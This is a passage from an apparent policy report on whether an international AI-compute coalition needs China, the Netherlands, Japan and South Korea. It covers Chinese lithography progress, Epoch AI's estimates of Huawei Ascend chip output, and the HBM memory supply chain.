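Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group makes the Chinese immersion machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* named the company in July 2026, a day after The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* described an unnamed maker in Shanghai. Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has absorbed engineers from SMEE, China's established lithography firm, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

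"Mass production" overstates the company's plans, which are for about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware, so the planned output is about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and about 15% in 2027. The first machines are due to go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will use them to test production lines rather than to make chips in volume.

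The Aishengna machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm, or in theory 5 nm, through multipatterning. But its makers have published no figures for throughput, overlay or yield. Multipatterning depends on all three, because each extra exposure of a layer adds alignment error and delay. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* compared an earlier Yuliangsheng version, which SMIC began testing in September 2025, with a model that ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC hoped to use the Yuliangsheng version in a production line from 2027.

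SMEE's record gives some reason to discount these plans. It announced a 28 nm-capable immersion machine in 2023 and has never deployed it. The most advanced machine it ships is a dry one, without the layer of water, for 90 nm-class chips. Still, the new machines will have customers even if they are mediocre. Since the end of 2025, China has required fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers, and fabs will struggle to meet that requirement in lithography without Aishengna.

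The new machines still depend on Japan for many critical components, and supplier delays have held 2026 production to about five. To block these machines as well as ASML's, a coalition would need Japan at least as much as the Netherlands. The plan for 20 machines in 2027 depends on Japanese parts continuing to arrive or Chinese suppliers learning to make them within about a year. Either could happen, but given that uncertainty and the missing test results, 20 working machines by the end of 2027 looks optimistic.

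### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

Most of what outsiders know about China's EUV machine comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said a team in a high-security laboratory completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machine is about the size of a school bus. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

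The team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and about 100 recent graduates who take lithography machines apart and put them back together. It gets parts from older ASML machines, second-hand markets and, according to two of Reuters' sources, the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, despite export restrictions. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

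This explains how the team could build one machine so quickly, but the same approach would not work for 50. The supply of salvaged components is limited, and a fleet would need new ones of consistent quality. Someone in China therefore has to learn to make each part.

Optics seem to be the hardest part. Reuters' sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those of ZEISS. An institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by bringing EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, the company had expected optics to be its biggest problem, but ZEISS solved it early and the light source then caused years of delay. China may have to solve the optics and the light source at the same time.

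Reuters reported in December 2025 that the machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the Reuters report as Western anxiety but did not deny that the laboratory exists, as Asia Times noted.

### Competing light sources

Several Chinese groups are working on the EUV light source, and no public evidence shows which design the Shenzhen machine uses. Asia Times reports that one group, led by Lin Nan, who worked at ASML until 2021, heats tin with a solid-state laser rather than the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. Lin's team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, slightly more than the 3.2% a Dutch research centre achieved in a comparable experiment in 2019. The commercial standard is 5.5%, according to the article, and Lin's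 team thinks it can eventually pass that. But a small laser can be efficient and still produce too little light for a factory.

Zhao Yongpeng's team at the Harbin Institute of Technology vaporises tin with a laser, then passes a high-voltage discharge through it. Chinese media put the source's output at around 100 watts, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's. Some analysts doubt that such designs can scale much further, and ASML's history partly supports them. Its first EUV prototypes used a discharge source, but in September 2008 ASML said its production machines would use laser plasma instead. It had just reached 100 watts in bursts with laser plasma, and its customers' first EUV-made products came eleven years later.

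In October 2026, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed the most recent prototype EUV light source in Shanghai. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies power and long-term stability as its main obstacles. The company estimates that 90% of the prototype's parts are Chinese. Its product page lists a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, though it is unclear whether these specifications describe the exhibited model. ASML's sources typically run for well over a year before the collector needs replacing, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

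Langdao does not say where it measured the 15 watts. If it measured at the intermediate focus, the source turns 1.5% of its laser power into light that a scanner could use, compared with about 1.2% for ASML's 250-watt source of 2018, which used 21.5 kilowatts of laser power. Langdao would then have a small but fairly efficient source, and could concentrate on finding a laser 17 times as powerful and keeping the machine clean and cool. But if it measured at the plasma, a collector like ASML's, which reflected 41% of the light, would leave only about 6 watts.

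ASML is meanwhile improving its own light sources. It tested a 1,000-watt source in 2025 and hopes to have it in commercial use by 2030, but a spokesperson told heise online (*EUV Lithography*) that the tests were a research milestone and that other parts of the scanner would also have to change. TechSpot expects such machines to process more than 330 wafers an hour. China would need to match this to compete for ASML's customers, but not to make its own AI chips.

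### How long ASML took

| Year | ASML's progress with EUV |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Starts its EUV programme |
| 2001 | Assigns a small team to build a prototype |
| 2006 | Ships two prototypes to research centres |
| 2008 | One of them produces the first full-field test chips |
| 2010 | Ships a pre-production machine to Samsung |
| 2013 | Ships the first production machine |
| 2017–2018 | Reaches 250 watts in machines for customers |
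| 2019 | Samsung sells the first phones containing EUV-made chips |

The dates come mainly from Hofman and Fomenkov. Reuters says ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but Hofman says the work only began that year.

A machine that can print a chip may still be years from commercial use. ASML's 2006 prototype needed more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. Eleven years passed between the first test chips and the first commercial product, even though ASML had ZEISS, the laser maker TRUMPF and the source developer Cymer as suppliers, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the research. Part of the delay came from work beyond building the scanner, since chipmakers also had to develop masks, resists and design software, and learn to use the machines.

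China should be faster than ASML was in some respects, because it knows the goal is achievable, has hired people who reached it before, and can skip designs that ASML tried and abandoned. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "no doubt" technically feasible and that only the timeline was uncertain. But China cannot openly buy from ASML's suppliers, and Nikon and Canon never brought an EUV machine to market despite decades of experience in lithography.

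### What each forecast counts as success

Published dates for Chinese lithography range from 2028 to after 2036, but most of the spread comes from counting different achievements.

| Who made the forecast | Date | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' sources | 2028 | Working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project, quoted by Reuters | 2030 | Working chips from the prototype |
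| Langdao's exhibition staff | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Mass production of a light source, without the scanner |
| Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University | Probably after 2036 | An EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing |
| Tom's Hardware, reporting on a UBS analyst's note | 2028 to 2031 | Immersion DUV machines in large numbers |

China's prototype has already reached first light, the earliest milestone. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for a first working chip and come from the same small group of anonymous sources, so articles that repeat them add no evidence. Reuters, which first reported the 2028 target, described it as producing working chips on the prototype. The Star calls it a target for mass production, which is probably a misreading.

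Ahn told The Star in April 2026 that China could manage a one-off demonstration, but that a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely "within the next decade". The headline's "not likely this decade" is a weaker claim. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reported similar doubts in October, but Ahn was again one of the experts, so the two articles are not independent. Ahn and Reuters' sources could both be right, because a laboratory could print its first chip in 2030 and still be years away from running a factory.

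In September 2026 the UBS analyst Francois-Xavier Bouvignies wrote that Chinese toolmakers "seem to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". The Tom's Hardware headline, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, applies this to EUV, but the article discusses lithography tools in general. Either reading is plausible, because in 2004 ASML was two years from shipping an EUV prototype and had also just developed immersion lithography. It expected to ship 20 to 25 immersion machines in 2006, about as many as Aishengna plans for 2027. If the comparison is to EUV and China keeps to ASML's pace, test chips would follow in about 2030 and commercial products in about 2041.

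China will probably move faster than ASML did, given what it can copy. Suppose it prints a first chip between 2028 and 2031 and then takes five or six years to reach commercial production, half as long as ASML took. Volume production would begin between about 2033 and 2037. Halving the time is a guess, and the optics could easily make it wrong. An earlier date would require China to have solved problems that no public report suggests it has solved. An exposed wafer from Shenzhen, and then a second machine built from new parts, would be more convincing signs of progress than another light source.

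The Netherlands is therefore likely to remain the only country able to supply EUV machines at scale until at least 2033. China could join the Netherlands and Japan as a supplier of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031, though Japan could delay this by withholding parts.

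## How much AI computing power can China make before it has EUV?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, will probably produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Their combined rated performance would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will make that year. These estimates come from a 2026 model by Epoch AI, in which a shortage of memory currently limits Huawei more than its lack of EUV does. Despite Huawei's small share, 880,000 H100s would be enough for a very large training run.

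### How Epoch AI's model works

China makes little of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei needs for its accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI therefore starts with the silicon wafers that Chinese memory makers devote to HBM. It estimates how much working memory those wafers yield, gives Huawei a share, and divides by the amount in each chip:

chips = usable HBM × Huawei's share / HBM per chip

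It then converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that AI developers use to save time and memory. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do about 1,000 trillion, so the Ascend counts as about half an H100.

| Main inputs | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafer starts for HBM, per month at year-end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
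| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | – | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | – | 52% | 44% | 44% |

CXMT is China's largest memory maker. In the model, a smaller firm, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls because other Chinese chip designers want the same memory.

The wafer figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) reconciled them with CXMT's stock-market filings in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. The later figures are partly a guess about Chinese policy. Ordinary memory currently earns CXMT more than HBM and gives over three times as many bits per wafer, so Wang and colleagues assume the government will push the company towards HBM. They expect CXMT to have a total capacity of about 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, with a fifth used for HBM.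 If the government insisted on two-fifths, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM could roughly double.

Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer rate only at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

### Output in 2026, 2028 and 2030

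Chips with Chinese HBM make up only a small part of Huawei's expected 2026 production. The last column below uses Epoch AI's total and counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
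| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia is on course to make 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share rises to no more than 6%. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but even a large error in it would not change the total much. The total depends more on the figure for the 950PR, which comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship.

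The foreign stockpile should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia could make nearly 100 million. Epoch says Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, though the 2026 figures give a share closer to 0.5%. Even if Huawei's output is at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

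China could make more than that 1% on its own, because the figure leaves out the 950PR, which uses slower memory that CXMT can already supply in quantity. Adding those chips to the ones with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, where slow memory matters relatively little. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but the company could change them if HBM stayed scarce.

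Epoch AI offers a rough calculation for 2030 rather than a full forecast. If Chinese firms start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12–18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028. The wafer assumption is generous, since one published estimate puts total Chinese capacity at 1.4 million a month. Scaling the result down in proportion gives about 8 to 13 million. Both ranges also depend on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has not published specifications.

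### Why large dies are expensive for SMIC

Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die is. If defects are equally dense everywhere, yield falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone chips work. With the same D, an 800 mm² die, which is near the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, would have a yield of 0.7^(800/137), or about 12%.

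The same formula gives the two middle rows below. The last column allows for incomplete dies at the edge of a 300 mm wafer.

| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum | 800 mm² | 12% | 8 |

The Ascend 950 and 910C each contain two logic dies, so at these yields a wafer provides enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 is less powerful than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much total computing power. Actual yields may be higher, because designers can switch off damaged parts of a die and still sell it.

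This probably explains why Huawei's newest accelerator, the 950, is slower on paper than its predecessor, the 910C. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also noticed the decline and suggested that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China.

### Does SMIC have enough wafers?

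Forecasters disagree widely about how many wafers SMIC and other Chinese foundries can process at 7 nm and below. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC of 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026, Nikkei put output at under 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030. UBS heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, as quoted in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm-class logic chips*.

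The 2030 target looks out of reach. The industry association SEMI forecasts that world capacity at 7 nm and below will be 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028, according to a news item from SMM. To meet the target, China would have to add capacity equal to more than a third of that total, using older lithography machines.

Even Nikkei's low figure is enough for Huawei's current plans, though. At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 43,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 4,000 a month. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a different method. They calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, and that it could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. They expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone, close to Epoch AI's 240,000 for the 950DT.

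Logic chip capacity could become scarce again by 2030. Epoch AI's optimistic case implies 3 to 4.5 million Ascend 980s, each with about eight times the computing power of a 950. If transistors became only 20% denser and yields did not improve, making those chips would take very roughly 70,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Better designs and yields would reduce that, but SMIC would still have to give AI chips a much larger share of its capacity than it does now.

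SMIC has little spare capacity. Zhang (2026) reported in *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* that SMIC used 97.3% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, most of it for older kinds of chip. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that equipment was taking longer to arrive and that the industry expected shortages to last until at least mid-2028. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer to finished package, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Most of the logic for chips to be sold in mid-2027 is therefore already in production.

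### From scarce memory to weak chips

Epoch AI splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors: how much usable HBM each company has, and how much computing power each installs per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

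The memory gap is shrinking as CXMT expands and wastes fewer wafers, but the gap in chip performance is growing because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. TSMC's process for Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million, and its next one should add only about 20%. Huawei still plans to double performance with each generation, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. It also plans to stack logic dies, but not in Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia's best chip is now nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027.

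A coalition therefore hurts Huawei most now by withholding memory, but withholding EUV will matter almost as much by 2028. The exact split between the two is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chips will carry. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes each, but early reports said a terabyte. If each chip carries more memory, Nvidia could build fewer chips from the same memory supply, and Huawei's share would be higher.

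### How far to trust the comparison

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire made a similar comparison but did not model memory. His middle case had Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his aggressive case doubled both. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

McGuire was arguing against American sales of a stronger Nvidia chip to China, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, but his aggressive case was generous to Huawei. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. The two analyses also agree on Huawei's share, but both take chip performance from the same company roadmaps, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

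Those roadmaps can change. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), though Huawei also admitted that it could not keep up with demand. An earlier launch could raise Huawei's output somewhat in 2027, but it would not increase the supply of memory.

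Both comparisons cover only part of China's output. Cambricon, the best-known of Huawei's Chinese rivals, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. TrendForce doubts that SMIC can spare the wafers (*Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup*, 2025). Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at about 80%, which implies a national total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if the other designers used their HBM as efficiently as Huawei.

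The other side also has suppliers besides Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the accelerators it develops with Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to how the chips perform in use. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The estimated advantage grows to eight or ten times in training, because Huawei's large clusters lose more time to communication and failures. It shrinks to about three times in running finished models, which depends more on memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents therefore overstate how useful Huawei's chips are for training and understate how useful they are for running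 models.

Software accounts for part of the training gap. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run for one model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei claims 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, which is few for a company hoping to displace Nvidia. The software should improve with more use, and Chinese developers have strong reasons to help, but no one has shown how quickly it will improve.

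### Enough for a large training run

A country making 4% of Nvidia's output could still train a dangerous model if 4% were enough. Cunningham's assumptions allow a rough test. Suppose the chips use 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, achieve 30% of their peak speed, and make progress three-quarters of the time. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, N H100-equivalents would perform

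N × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 0.75 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ N × 1.7 × 10²¹

operations. The table applies this to published estimates of training runs.

| Training run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | Under 1% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | Under 2% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 290,000 | 33% |
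| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 750,000 | 85% |
| Largest model of 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 12 million | 13 times as much |

The first two estimates are Cunningham's, and the one for Kimi K3 assumes that Moonshot used as much training data as Meituan did. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. The last two figures come from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another post there, *My picture of the present in AI*, also puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations. That estimate is based on the power and chips available to AI companies, since Anthropic has not published a figure.

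On these numbers, Huawei's 2026 chips could do three training runs the size of the largest known one in 90 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips needed, though the older 910C does not support the usual 8-bit format. China can also add each year's production to the accelerators it already has.

Chinese developers' actual use of domestic chips is much more modest. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and thinks the run took about 33 days on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B, but Meituan has not disclosed how long training took or how efficiently the chips ran. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing power as training LongCat. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese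 developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models.

One developer couldn't easily get a third of Huawei's output either. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models, which is half the number of 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%. By Cunningham's estimate, the final training run may also take a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model.

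The chips would also have to work together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A 90-day training run using the whole site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, just over a quarter of the Grok 4 estimate.

China is much further from keeping up with the largest training runs as they grow. Those runs would need 12 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 6 million with 8-bit arithmetic, while Huawei would be making about 1 million a year with Chinese HBM. A coalition that wanted only to keep outsiders from matching the largest models could therefore probably do without China until at least 2028. But a coalition could not enforce the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement without China as a member, because Huawei already makes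 far more chips than a developer would need to exceed that limit.

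## How long will high-bandwidth memory depend on South Korea?

A coalition probably can't do without South Korea's memory makers before the early 2030s. SK Hynix and Samsung earned more than four-fifths of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026. Micron, the only other large supplier, is American but makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. China's CXMT has begun making a fairly recent kind of HBM, though at least 70% of it is unusable.

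### How HBM is made

HBM is stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes the extra manufacturing steps. The fab etches narrow vertical holes into each wafer and fills them with metal, so that power and data can pass between layers. It then attaches the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back away until the metal shows, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The vertical connections take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary memory chip from a similar process.

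The manufacturer then stacks 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the processor. Samsung and Micron bond the layers one at a time, with heat, pressure and a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and removes heat better. It gets the compound from NAMICS of Japan under an exclusive deal, according to Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*

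One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, including all the good dies in it. If each bond succeeds with probability b, a stack of n memory dies survives with probability

stack yield = bⁿ

| Success rate per bond | 8 dies | 12 dies | 16 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

An experienced manufacturer can therefore add layers with only a modest loss of output, while a beginner loses a large share. Actual losses are probably higher than those in the table, because slight tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up over several. Even the leading firms have trouble with tall stacks. Wang and colleagues say this is one reason Nvidia's Rubin Ultra should use 12-die stacks rather than 16-die ones.

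### Where the memory comes from

| | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Forecast share of bits, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% | 39% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| South Korea | 79% | 83% | 80% |

The revenue shares come from Counterpoint Research and the forecast from the bank UBS. Micron had 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter. Samsung may already have taken the lead from SK Hynix. Bernstein, another bank, put Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The change hardly matters to a coalition of states, because the two South Korean companies' combined share stays at about 80%.

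Bernstein based its estimate on exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, and from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK Hynix produces its HBM. Malaysia received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, so a coalition that wanted to track memory would have to track it there too.

Micron is a US company with 18% of the HBM market, but it makes almost none of its HBM in the United States. It makes the dies mainly in Japan and Taiwan and does most of its stacking in Taichung, Taiwan.

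Several new plants should slowly change this. The dates below come from company plans or press reports of those plans, and most of the Micron information is from late 2025 or early 2026.

| Site | Owner | Purpose | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Micron | HBM stacking | Significant output in 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho, first fab | Micron | DRAM wafers | Mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | DRAM wafers | Second half of 2027 |
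| Hiroshima, Japan, expansion | Micron | DRAM, mainly for HBM | About 2028 |
| Boise, Idaho, second fab | Micron | DRAM wafers | End of 2028 |
| West Lafayette, Indiana | SK Hynix | HBM stacking | 2029 |
| Clay, New York | Micron | DRAM wafers | About 2030 |

Micron began building its Hiroshima expansion in July 2026 as part of a ¥1.5 trillion ($9.3 billion) investment, according to *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026). SK Hynix's Indiana plant is running a year late, and even once it opens it will do little to reduce dependence on South Korea, because it will stack dies but not make them. *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (Voltgrid News, 2026) found that only one of six planned packaging and substrate plants, Micron's, had a stated start date before 2028.

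### Could Micron replace South Korea?

If South Korea stayed outside a coalition, the members could lose most of their HBM, and outsiders might be able to buy South Korean HBM. More production by Micron would help with the members' shortage but wouldn't keep South Korean HBM from outsiders.

Micron would need a long time to replace South Korea's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Wang and colleagues' forecasts imply that Micron could process about 590,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2028. In the same forecasts, CXMT makes 100,000 HBM wafers a month, or 12% of the world total, which leaves roughly 730,000 for all other producers. Micron could not make that many even if it produced only HBM.

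American factories alone could supply much less. Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035 and hopes eventually to make 40% of its DRAM there (Chen, 2026, *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*). Forty percent of Micron's forecast capacity for 2028 would be about 236,000 wafers a month, a third of what the coalition would need. Micron has also committed $500 million to America's only plant for blank 300 mm wafers and signed a ten-year supply deal (James, 2026, *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*).

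The new plants will also need bonding machines, another South Korean strength. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, had a near monopoly on the machines that bond HBM layers. When SK Hynix ordered from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers, and SK Hynix risked being unable to ship its main products within months or even weeks. It placed a small order with Hanmi and got the engineers back. Besi of the Netherlands and ASMPT of Singapore are working on competing machines, so dependence on South Korea for bonding machines may end sooner than dependence on it for the memory itself.

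A coalition could also accept having fewer chips. If Micron's share of HBM output matches its 18% share of revenue, and all of that memory went into chips like Nvidia's, it would support about 8 million H100-equivalents a year. That is about nine times Huawei's expected output in 2026. Losing South Korean supply would be very expensive for the members, but they would still have far more new computing power than China makes today.

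They would have much more trouble keeping South Korean memory from outsiders. In a smuggling scenario, Epoch AI estimates that getting ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but open sales from South Korea could reach it. However much HBM Micron makes, the coalition will therefore need South Korea as a member for as long as outsiders cannot make enough good HBM themselves.

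The United States can take some action without South Korea's agreement. American rules announced in December 2024 restrict sales of advanced HBM to China by all three suppliers, including the Korean ones. Some memory still reaches China. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in other countries that ship partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the memory and put it on Chinese accelerators. South Korea's government could use its export records to help find these routes.

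South Korea also has unusually little to lose by cooperating at the moment. Its reluctance over Chip 4 in 2022 came partly from fear of losing Chinese sales, but its memory makers can now sell nearly everything they produce elsewhere. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%, and it has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter*). Wang and colleagues think the DRAM shortage could last through 2028. Once it ends, Korean firms may need their Chinese customers more, so a coalition would do better to get a firm commitment from South Korea before then.

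### HBM4 and the foundries

The base die limits how much data a stack can move. Memory makers used to produce it with their own DRAM processes, but the latest generation, HBM4, needs so many fast connections that a foundry's logic process works better. SK Hynix gets its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, while Samsung has its own foundry. Zakaria reports that both companies' HBM4 exceeds 10 gigabits per second per connection. Micron kept a DRAM-process base die for HBM4, and Zakaria puts its speed at about 9 gigabits and doubts Micron's claim of 11. For the next version, HBM4E, Micron has also turned to TSMC.

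Micron is a weaker substitute for South Korean suppliers because its best memory will depend on Taiwan, even if the memory dies come from Idaho. That dependence also changes which states could block HBM4E supply.

| Supplier | Memory dies | Base die | Who could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Taiwan | South Korea or Taiwan |
| Samsung | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea |
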